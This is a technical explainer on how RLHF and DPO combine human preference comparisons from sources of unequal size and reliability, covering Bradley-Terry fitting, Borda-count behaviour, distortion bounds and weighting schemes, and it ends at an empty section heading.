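# Combining human preference data from unequal sources into one training signal: weighting and normalisation

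## How human comparisons become one training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Annotators look at two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers fit a scoring model to those choices, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, this way in 2022, and the makers of many leading chat models have since used some form of it.

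The judgements come from many people, and often from several datasets collected for different purposes. Some contributors supply far more judgements than others. Contributors also differ in how careful they are, how they use rating scales and what they consider a good answer. Training requires a single number for each answer, so developers have to combine the judgements.

A *comparison* is one annotator's judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. A *source* is an annotator, a group of annotators or a whole dataset that contributed a block of comparisons. *Pooling*, usually the default, means fitting one model to all the comparisons, weighting them equally and ignoring which annotator made them.

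### What an annotator sees and records

Anthropic's early data collection, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), is a good example of the basic task. A crowdworker wrote a message in a chat window, saw two candidate responses and picked the more helpful and honest one to continue with. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. In a separate "red-teaming" task, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was. Anthropic dropped comparisons at the weakest setting and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight".

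For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

Other projects collect graded preferences or ratings, but according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to reduce such data to a chosen and a rejected response. Training therefore usually starts from a list of triples, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Meta kept the strength of preference as a margin in the loss for Llama 2, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

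### From choices to a reward

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose that a person values two responses at u₁ and u₂, their *utilities*. The model gives the probability of choosing the first as

P(first chosen) = σ(u₁ − u₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The utility difference is the log odds of the choice. Adding the same constant to both utilities does not change this probability, so comparisons can identify only differences in utility, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

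The formula has no term for who is choosing. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) interpret it to mean that each response has one fixed utility, which a randomly drawn annotator perceives with a personal bias. On their reading, the difference between the annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, so people differ only by random variation around a shared value. That assumption may be tolerable for careless clicks, but it is much stronger when two groups want different things.

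A *reward model* is a network that gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), meant to play the part of the utility. Developers fit it by minimising the cross-entropy loss over all comparisons:

L(r) = − Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. If the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. Equal scores add 0.69, and a 2-point lead for the rejected response adds 2.13. Each comparison pulls the two scores apart with a force equal to the probability that the model still gives to the opposite choice. A comparison that the model already predicts well therefore pulls only weakly.

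In reward modelling, each response is typically compared with only one other response, once, so N responses yield about N/2 comparisons. By contrast, a public chatbot ranking cited by Sun and colleagues had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. N/2 comparisons are too few to estimate a separate utility for each response, so the network has to predict scores from features of the text. With a linear scoring layer, the fit amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. This matters for combining sources because one annotator's judgement on one prompt also shifts the scores of responses that the annotator never read.

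Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual second stage of RLHF. There the language model π maximises reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a reference model π_ref. The best model under that objective has a known form:

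π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The awkward Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

L_DPO = − Σ log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

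This is the same loss with a different expression for the score, and the question of how to combine sources carries over unchanged.

### Why size becomes influence

Both losses are plain sums over comparisons. Grouping the terms by source shows what the sum does:

L = Σ over sources s of n_s × (average loss on source s),

where n_s is the number of comparisons from source s. A source with nine times as many comparisons has nine times the say. Papers often write an average in place of the sum, but dividing everything by the same total leaves the minimum where it was. The n_s act as weights although nobody chose them as weights. They follow from budgets, from collection schedules and from how much work individual annotators took on.

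A source's influence here means its share of the total loss. Sources that cover different prompts affect each other only through the network's shared parameters, so a small source can still largely determine the scores on a topic that no other source covers. When sources contain judgments of the same kind of response, the scores tend to follow the larger source's preferences.

InstructGPT's developers made one change to the plain sum, dividing the loss on each prompt by its number of pairs. They did this mainly because the overlapping comparisons from one ranking made the reward model overfit. Lambert notes that without this correction, prompts with more ranked responses would contribute more loss simply because they generate more pairs. The correction applies only to prompts, so the share of the loss from each annotator or dataset still depends on its volume of data.

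### Four ways in which sources differ

The most visible difference between sources is their size. The comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected fall into blocks of 44,000, 42,000, 52,000, 2,000 and 22,000. If each comparison has equal weight, the largest block makes up 32% of the total and the smallest, a batch of red-teaming data, makes up 1.2%. Individual contributions were also uneven, with roughly 20 crowdworkers accounting for about 80% of the data at one stage.

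The other three differences show up only in data that record which person gave each judgement. The most useful such dataset here is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The project recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants from 75 countries, and 1,396 of them held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see (later papers often call it a 0 to 100 scale). A pseudonymous ID links each score to a survey of the participant's background and views. Four distinct scores can be converted into six comparisons, but the scores cannot be recovered from the comparisons.

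*Reliability* is the probability that an annotator's label matches the answer the designers want to recover. An annotator who gives the same item different labels cannot match that answer every time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM participant who scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This case is extreme because a greeting gives people little to judge, but in 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair scored by one person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

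Participants also use the scale differently. Some score within a narrow band, some spread their scores out, and some start from a higher baseline. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) predicted PRISM scores from a reward model's output, first with one straight line for everybody and then with a slope and offset fitted to each participant. The adjustment cut the typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.58%. Reducing each person's scores to comparisons removes this problem, since a generous and a harsh rater with the same ordering produce identical labels, but it also discards any real information about how much better one answer was.

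Finally, people hold different values. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' ratings, one Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia relative to its overall rank, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of that movement is probably chance, since the ranking also changed noticeably across samples of 100 people. But differences between people persisted even on nearly identical prompts such as "Does God exist?". In the US sample, the model people chose most often won only 45% of the time when shown with three others.

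One can rarely tell from a single disagreement which of these differences caused it. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judge every pair of responses. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, took the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The two groups preferred opposite responses in 9.2% of these pairs. The crowdworkers may have made mistakes, or the experts may have had different tastes, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

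### What most datasets leave out

Many preference datasets would not support even that much analysis because they have only one label per comparison, partly for reasons of cost. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, even though using more labelers improved agreement. On a subset with enough overlap, the majority of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for one labeler. Single labels are common enough that, in an experiment on MultiPref, *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of the four annotations per pair at random to simulate typical RLHF data.

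A single label cannot show whether nearly everybody prefers the chosen answer or opinion is evenly split. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, and on some pairs the labels were spread almost evenly over the options. The paper reports that existing datasets typically have about three labels per item. Other datasets use a varied group of annotators but give each a separate set of responses, which makes it impossible to estimate disagreement on a given pair, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes.

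Annotator identities are often missing as well. According to *MixDPO* (2026), about 115 annotators produced Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, but the release does not attach annotator information to individual samples. PRISM keeps identities, but only one participant scores each conversation, so developers can estimate a person's habits but cannot directly test whether two people agree on the same item. When a dataset has neither repeated labels nor identities, developers can tell only which dataset a comparison came from, and they may know nothing about that dataset except its size.

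### An example with two datasets

In an invented example, two datasets compare a brief answer with a detailed one. Dataset A has 9,000 comparisons, of which 60% favour the brief answer. Dataset B has 1,000 comparisons, of which 20% favour the brief answer.

| | Comparisons | Favour the brief answer | Share | Fitted reward difference, brief minus detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A alone | 9,000 | 5,400 | 60% | 0.41 |
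| Dataset B alone | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | −1.39 |
| Pooled | 10,000 | 5,600 | 56% | 0.24 |

If d is the reward difference, the pooled loss is −5,600 log σ(d) − 4,400 log(1 − σ(d)). It is smallest when σ(d) equals the observed share of 0.56, which gives d = ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. The fitted probability differs from A's share by 4 percentage points and from B's by 36.

Later training can magnify a difference as small as 0.24. Under the formula above for the best model, training multiplies the odds of writing the brief answer by e^(0.24/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is about 11, so a language model that starts out equally likely to write either answer ends up writing the brief one 92% of the time. It does so even though the brief answer won only 56% of the comparisons in the data and lost 80% of B's.

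Pooling the data settles three decisions, usually without anyone stating them. One is what the signal should estimate. The pooled 0.24 describes a comparison drawn at random from this collection. A developer might instead want to estimate the average utility across all annotators, or the correct answer to a question that B's annotators understand better. Developers can't tell whether a weighting is right until they specify what they want to estimate.

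Another decision is how much weight to give each source. Pooling gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1 because of their sizes, whereas equal weights would reverse the preference.

The developer must still decide which units to add the sources in. Pooling adds up choices. Averaging the two fitted reward differences instead, with the same weights, gives 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 1.39 = 0.23, which is almost the same as the pooled result in this example. The gap can be far larger when one source uses scores out of 100 and another uses reward differences of 1 or 2, because the source with the bigger numbers then dominates the total whatever weights the developer intended.

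## What simple pooling does when annotators disagree

When annotators rank two responses differently, a single score per response can match only one of the rankings, and under simple pooling the loss function determines which. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) therefore describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules, comparable to vote-counting rules. Theorists have identified the rule that the Bradley-Terry loss implements and worked out how far its results can fall below the best average utility.

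### Pooling ranks responses by Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that scores an option by how often voters prefer it to the other options. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count when its input omits something that affects people's choices. They call the missing information hidden context. It may be the annotator's identity or, when a developer merges two datasets, the instructions each group of annotators received.

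Let p(a, c) be the share of comparisons between a and c that a wins, with a response's comparison against itself counted as half a win. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, c) over all responses c. At the minimum of the pooled loss, no small change to any reward can reduce the loss further. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c).

So the fitted model gives each response the same total wins as it has in the data. If r(a) is no higher than r(b), then each term σ(r(a) − r(c)) is no larger than σ(r(b) − r(c)), because σ is increasing, and a's total wins cannot exceed b's. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher reward.

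*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this ranking differs from the ranking by average utility. In the example, two types of annotator, A and B, are equally common.

| Response | Utility to A | Utility to B | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.62 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 0.55 |
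| Third | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.34 |

The second response has the highest average utility and wins 50.2% of its direct comparisons with the first, so pooling would rank it first if the data contained only those two. Adding the third response, which is nobody's favourite, reverses the order. The first response beats the third 86% of the time, but the second beats it only 63% of the time, because type A slightly prefers the third to the second. Fitting all three pairs therefore puts the first response 0.32 above the second.

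The ranking also depends on which responses the developer compares. To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of political groups from their answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each answer option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. More data would not remove this dependence, since the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons.

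The theorem assumes that developers draw all pairs equally often and that each response can take any reward, but neither assumption holds for a real reward model. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) stresses that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model must score text that no annotator has seen. The Borda result is best read as the ranking that the loss pushes the model towards, while the model's actual ranking also depends on the network's shared parameters.

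Often this tendency does no harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each response. Ordinary noise may meet this condition, but it fails when one response divides people more than the alternatives do. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less often. This benefits the majority slightly and harms the poorer students a great deal.

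They also tested pooling on real data, the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic's public dataset. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a model into a harmful answer. The harmlessness model scored the harmful response higher on 3.7% of these prompts, the helpfulness model on 52.4%, and the pooled model on 25.1%. The pooled model kept most of the helpfulness model's accuracy on ordinary prompts (68.2% against 72.6%), so pooling had produced a compromise between the two goals that no one had chosen. A variant that predicts a spread of utilities for each response, and scores the response by the low end, cut the 25.1% to 13.4% but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points.

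### Strong preferences lose part of their strength

The Borda result describes the ranking but not whose preferences shape it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, answer that question for a simplified model. Suppose that a list of features φ(x) describes each response x, and that a person with taste vector θ values it at θ · φ(x). Let X be the difference between the features of two responses. Fitting one taste vector θ̂ to everybody's comparisons gives the condition

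E[σ(X · θ̂) X] = E[σ(X · θ) X],

where the left side averages over pairs of responses and the right side over pairs and people. This is the matching of wins from the Borda proof, applied to features instead of individual responses.

If X follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, a result called Stein's lemma allows one to replace E[g(X) X] with Σ times the average gradient of g. The gradient of σ(X · θ) is σ′(X · θ) θ, so the condition becomes

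Σ E[σ′(X · θ̂)] θ̂ = Σ E[σ′(X · θ) θ].

Cancelling Σ, and noting that E[σ′(X · θ̂)] is just a positive number, leaves

θ̂ ∝ E[w(θ) θ], with w(θ) = E_X[σ′(X · θ)].

The weight w depends on the slope σ′, which equals p(1 − p), where p is the person's probability of choosing the first response. This is the variance of a yes-or-no choice, so pooling weights each person's tastes by how unpredictable their choices are. Someone who picks at random on every pair has a weight of 0.25, while someone who nearly always knows which answer they prefer has a weight close to zero.

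In Aouad and colleagues' formula, people with stronger preferences have more influence on the fit, but their influence grows more slowly than the strength of their preferences. With features of unit variance, a person whose taste vector has length 1 gets a weight of 0.21, and a person with the same tastes held ten times as strongly gets 0.039. Influence is weight times length, so the first person's is 0.21 and the second's is 0.39. The second person has less than twice the influence of the first, where average utility would give them ten times as much. As preferences grow stronger still, influence levels off at about 0.4. The formula therefore supports a milder conclusion than the one Aouad and colleagues draw, which is that in the limit the fit ignores the most decided people.

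This discounting can change the direction of the fitted tastes as well as their strength. In another of their examples, half the population has tastes (2, −1) and half has (0, 1), which average to (1, 0). The first half has stronger preferences, so it gets a lower weight than the second (0.14 versus 0.21). This turns the fitted vector about 13 degrees away from the average, towards the second half's tastes.

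Their simplest case has two types of people and one option, whose alternative is worth 0 to everyone. Suppose that 70% value the option at +1 and 30% at −4. Its average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so on average people are better off without it. The first group chooses it with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and the second with probability σ(−4) = 0.018. Overall, the option wins

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 51.7%

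of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward of ln(0.517/0.483) = +0.07. If the minority's utility falls from −4 to −100, average utility drops to −29.3, but the option still wins 51.2% of comparisons. The minority was already rejecting it almost every time, so its choices had no way to register the greater harm.

### Fitting the winner instead of the margin

The sign estimator proposed by Aouad and colleagues keeps the pooled data and changes the loss. Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching how often each response wins. Their loss counts only whether the model puts the chosen response on top:

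L = − E[ (2Y − 1) · sign(r(x₁) − r(x₂)) ],

where Y is 1 if the annotator chose x₁ and 0 otherwise. A wrong ordering costs the same however confident the model was, so the fit has no reason to misorder one pair in order to match the margin on another.

The method assumes that individual utility differences are symmetric around their average, so that for each person who favours one response over another by more than the average, someone else falls below the average by the same amount. Two responses with equal average utility then each win half the comparisons, and raising the average utility of one pushes its share above half. The majority therefore chooses the response with higher average utility in each pair, and the estimator recovers the right order. The Gaussian models of taste that economists commonly use satisfy this assumption. Ordinary pooling can fail even when the assumption holds,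 as in the 13-degree example.

The exact loss has no useful gradient and is hard to minimise in general, so in practice Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they steepen during training. For linear utilities, they prove that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

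The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated personas, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a taste vector to each persona, treated the average vector as the truth, and sampled comparisons from the personas.

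| | Pooling with cross-entropy | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average vector | 63.2° | 41.6° |
| Pairs ordered differently from average utility | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| The same, with 12 times the variance between personas | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The estimator also did better than a method that sorts users into two, three or five clusters and fits a reward model to each, even though the clustering method used information about which comparisons came from the same user. The number of wrongly ordered pairs, the measure that matters most, fell by a modest 29%. An angle of 41.6 degrees is still large, but it does less damage than it might because much of the error lies along features that seldom decide a comparison. It is encouraging that the estimator helped even though these personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. However, a language model generated their preferences,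 and they differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical pair.

The sign estimator does not fix the 70/30 case, where the distribution is lopsided. The majority favours the option, so the estimator ranks it first, as pooling does. A developer cannot tell from the data that the symmetry assumption has failed, because a population in which everyone values the option at +0.07 would produce the same 51.7%. Even when symmetry holds, the method recovers only the order of responses or, for linear utilities, the direction of the taste vector. It does not recover how much better one response is than another, which later training needs to weigh reward against the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With linear utilities, the developer can compensate by adjusting the strength of that penalty, but in general no such adjustment exists.

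### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose when comparisons fail to identify the response that is best on average. Their measure, *distortion*, is the highest average utility that any policy could reach divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. They take the worst case over all populations and assume unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that no utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable utility.

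In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses the first response with probability σ(λ(u₁ − u₂)). The *precision* λ multiplies utility differences, so a higher value means more consistent choices. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(λ) = (λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

If people pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, λ is 4.6 and D is 2.34.

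The proof uses a population in which a minority strongly prefers one response and the majority mildly prefers all the others. Take λ = 4.6 and suppose that 19% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while 81% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Because σ flattens out, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel, and every pair of responses splits 50–50. Response a has an average utility of 0.187 and each of the others has 0.081, a ratio of 2.3, but the comparisons don't reflect this difference. A method can therefore only guess, and when there are many responses it will nearly always miss a.

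Pooling gives a weaker guarantee than this limit allows. With no penalty for drifting from the reference model, its worst case at λ = 4.6 is above 2.34 and at most 5.5. Nash learning from human feedback does reach the limit. It trains toward a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a majority of comparisons.

The gap widens once the penalty applies. Suppose a and b are nearly always compared with a popular third response that the reference model almost never writes. The fit then concentrates on those common comparisons and may get the order of a and b wrong, even though the trained model can realistically choose only between a and b. In such cases, pooling's distortion can grow exponentially with λ, while Nash learning's stays at D. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether pooling does this badly when the compared responses come from the reference model itself, as they roughly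 do in many projects. Their bounds describe worst cases and do not estimate the loss in an actual dataset.

A good average can also hide a bad result for a particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the bound to any groups the developer names in advance, including overlapping ones such as parents and people over 50. Their algorithm maintains a policy for each group and serves each user a mixture of the policies for that user's groups. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most D, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If a group's members share a favourite response that the penalty permits, the group's distortion approaches 1.

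They tried this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The worst-off of six groups had an average distortion of 1.08 under their method and 1.28 under Nash learning. Serving coffees at random gave 1.12, so optimising for the whole population left some group worse off than chance would have. On synthetic ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the figures were 1.07 for their method and 1.36 for Nash learning. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after looking at a reserved sample, so the size of the gain may not carry over. The method also no longer uses a single training signal, and it requires data on each user's groups both in training and in use.

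### What annotator information makes possible

Shirali and colleagues argue that a developer who must train one policy for everyone should use the average of people's utilities as the reward. Comparisons determine each type's utilities only up to an added constant, so if a rule combines the types' utilities for a response into one score, its ranking should not depend on those constants. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' utilities plus a constant meets this requirement, and giving each person equal weight makes it the average. The requirement excludes rules such as maximising the utility of the worst-off type, since adding constants can change which type is worst off. It does not exclude the Borda count, which scores a response partly by the utilities of the other responses.

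It is impossible to learn average utility from anonymous comparisons. If we multiply everyone's utilities in a population by 100 and add enough indifferent people that the original members make up 1% of the total, the average utility of each response stays the same. But 99% of the comparisons are now coin flips, so all populations changed in this way yield almost the same data, whatever their average preferences were.

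Knowing which comparisons came from the same person breaks the deadlock. In the 70/30 case, suppose that people judge the same pair twice. They choose the option both times in 0.7 × 0.731² + 0.3 × 0.018² = 37% of cases. In a population without disagreement, the figure would be 0.517², or 27%. The excess shows that people differ and roughly by how much. Shirali and colleagues estimate this variance from pairs of labels by the same annotator and use it to correct the predicted choice probability:

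P(first chosen) ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) · V,

where d is the average utility difference and V its variance across people. In the 70/30 case d is −0.5 and V is 5.25. Without the correction, the model expects the option to win 38% of comparisons. With it, the model expects 53%, close to the actual 51.7%, so an average utility of −0.5 is now compatible with a narrow majority in favour. The procedure for estimating V is itself approximate and would return only 1.9 here, for a prediction of 43%. That may be part of the reason why a stronger correction than the theory prescribes worked better in their simulations. If the minority's utility is −100, the approximation breaks down altogether.

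If every type labels every pair, developers can learn the exact policy that maximises average utility by training only on pairs where all types agree. If the types choose independently, the odds that they all choose the first response rather than all choosing the second are e raised to the sum of their utility differences. For example, two equally common types with differences of +1 and −4 both choose the first response in 1.3% of cases and the second in 26.4%. The log of that ratio is −3, the sum of the differences, and dividing by the number of types gives the average, −1.5.

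The drawback is that this method discards 72% of the data in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. In a test with three artificial types who preferred long, short and medium-length text, the unanimous-pairs loss raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers redrew the labels on each pair until all three types agreed and did not account for the extra labels. A more practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores and relabel the data with the result. This uses all the comparisons, but the developer must know the types and have the resources to train a model for each.

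### Whether average utility deserves to be the target

Most of these results measure error as departure from average utility. Aouad and colleagues defend this standard with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It shows that society must rank uncertain prospects by the sum of individual utilities if three conditions hold: individuals and society both rank prospects consistently, society treats people alike, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. The standard also has practical advantages, since it coincides with the usual goal of RLHF when people agree and reflects severe harm to a minority, which a count of wins cannot do.

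Harsanyi's theorem concerns choices under risk, though, while the utilities in a Bradley-Terry model come from how consistently people choose between fixed texts. Averaging these utilities treats consistency as strength of feeling, but a careful annotator with mild tastes can choose as consistently as a careless one with strong tastes. Comparisons alone therefore do not show that one person's unit of utility equals another's.

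How strongly people feel is also a doubtful guide to what they are owed. Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose Pell Grant example is among the best arguments for average utility, warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A student who needs financial aid and a zealot who cannot bear to see a rival view discussed may report the same utilities, and under average utility either can outweigh many people with weaker preferences. The Borda count prevents this by limiting each person's influence on each comparison. That limit may be useful in a dataset open to the public, although voters can still sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

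Averages also ignore how utility is distributed. Shirali and colleagues use this case to criticise pooling for promoting mediocrity. Three equally common types of annotator judge a short, a medium and a long summary. One type values the long summary at 4, another values the short one at 4, and all three value the medium one at 1. Every other value is 0. The short and long summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, yet pooling picks the medium summary, which wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. Whether that is a mistake is debatable, because the medium summary has some value for all three types, while each of the others has none for two of them.

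None of these authors treats average utility as the only criterion. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of aggregation as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. The case for average utility is strongest when it is used as a check. If pooled rewards favour a response that greatly lowers average utility, as in the Pell Grant example, someone should have to justify the result. The case is weaker when the responses have similar averages and differ mainly in who benefits.

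A developer who accepts average utility as the target must still decide whose utility to average. The theorems assume that each comparison comes from a newly drawn member of the population, but in real datasets a few prolific annotators can supply most of the comparisons, as they did in Anthropic's early collection. If every comparison counts equally, even a perfect estimate of average utility in such data would mostly describe those few people.

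## Fixed weights for datasets and annotators of different sizes

The simplest way to stop a large source from dominating is to multiply each comparison's loss by a weight that depends on the size of its source. Developers can set these weights before training, knowing only how many comparisons each source contains.

### From equal comparisons to equal sources

Most such rules belong to one family. A comparison from a source with n comparisons gets the weight

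w = n^(−s),

so the source as a whole gets n · n^(−s) = n^(1−s). With s = 0 every comparison counts the same, which is pooling. With s = 1 every source has the same total weight, however large it is. With s = 1/2 a source's total weight grows with the square root of its size.

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels et al., 2025) describes the two ends of this range as the usual choices in DPO training. It calls s = 0 "uniform weighting" but also uses "uniform" for a baseline that samples every dataset equally often (s = 1). Readers of training reports therefore need to check which one "uniform" means.

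In the earlier example, 60% of dataset A's 9,000 comparisons favour the brief answer, compared with 20% of dataset B's 1,000.

| s | Weight of one B comparison (A = 1) | B's share of total weight | Weighted share favouring the brief answer | Fitted reward difference | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 56% | 0.24 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 25% | 50% | 0 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 9 | 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 3,600 |

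The choice of s determines which answer the trained model favours. If later training uses β = 0.1 and starts from a model that writes both answers equally often, the trained model writes the brief answer 92% of the time under s = 0, 50% under s = 1/2 and 2% under s = 1.

The comparisons alone cannot determine the right s, because the quantity being estimated changes with s. Pooling estimates how a comparison drawn at random from the whole collection would turn out. Equal source weights estimate how a random comparison from a randomly chosen source would turn out. The square root is best seen as a compromise, since it matches no natural population, but developers do use it. *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which presents a reward model for answers about images and video, weights ten source datasets by the square root of their size and then adds extra data for underrepresented tasks such as safety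 and reasoning. Its ablations test the scoring head, the response representation and the loss function, but not this weighting.

The share of a trained model's answers that agree with a source can also differ from that source's share of the weight. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven training sets, in which the first group's answer appeared in 0% to 100% of the examples in steps of 10%, and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by several methods, including DPO. On questions that the training data covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance under every method. On other questions, their answers shifted as the first group's share rose from 30% to 70% and changed little outside that range.

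Equal shares did not always produce a balanced model either. DPO on a balanced set barely shifted a Llama model that already leaned towards one party, and a strongly partisan model moved to the middle only when a clear majority of the examples opposed its lean. Plain supervised training on a roughly balanced set removed the lean. Developers who use DPO therefore have to consider the starting model's opinions as well as the data weights.

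### What unequal weights cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because it leans more heavily on fewer comparisons. *Effective sample size* measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same statistical precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

For s = 1 in the example, each A comparison has weight 1 and each B comparison has weight 9. Over all 10,000 comparisons, the weights sum to 18,000 and their squares sum to 90,000, so the effective sample size is 18,000² / 90,000 = 3,600. The developer therefore gets the same precision as from 3,600 equally weighted comparisons.

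The standard error of the weighted share rises only from about 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, while changing the weights moves the share itself by 16 points. This loss of precision matters more in a real dataset, where the comparisons are spread over thousands of prompts and each topic has few of them.

With k sources and equal weights (s = 1), the effective sample size is k² / Σ(1/n), which depends largely on the smallest source. For example, Anthropic's early data has five blocks, ranging from 2,000 to 52,000 comparisons. Equal weights would raise the block of 2,000 from 1.2% of the total to 20%, but the effective sample size would fall from 162,000 to about 41,000. Square-root weights (s = 1/2) would raise the small block to 5.4% and keep the effective sample size at about 140,000. The best practical argument for s = 1/2 is that it gives small sources noticeably more weight with only a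 modest loss of effective sample size.

A more principled statistical method is available when the sources are a fair sample from a wider population of sources. If true shares vary between sources with variance τ² and a single comparison has variance σ², the most precise estimate of the population average weights each source's share by 1/(τ² + σ²/n). This weight is nearly proportional to n for very small sources, as under pooling, and nearly constant for large ones, as under s = 1. The change happens around n = σ²/τ², which is only two or three comparisons in the two-dataset example. By this reasoning, sources that disagree as much as A and B and have thousands of comparisons each should count almost equally. The method's weakness is that it assumes a fair sample, which may be reasonable for annotators recruited to represent a public, but nobody draws datasets at random from a population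 of datasets.

### Reweighting the loss or resampling the data

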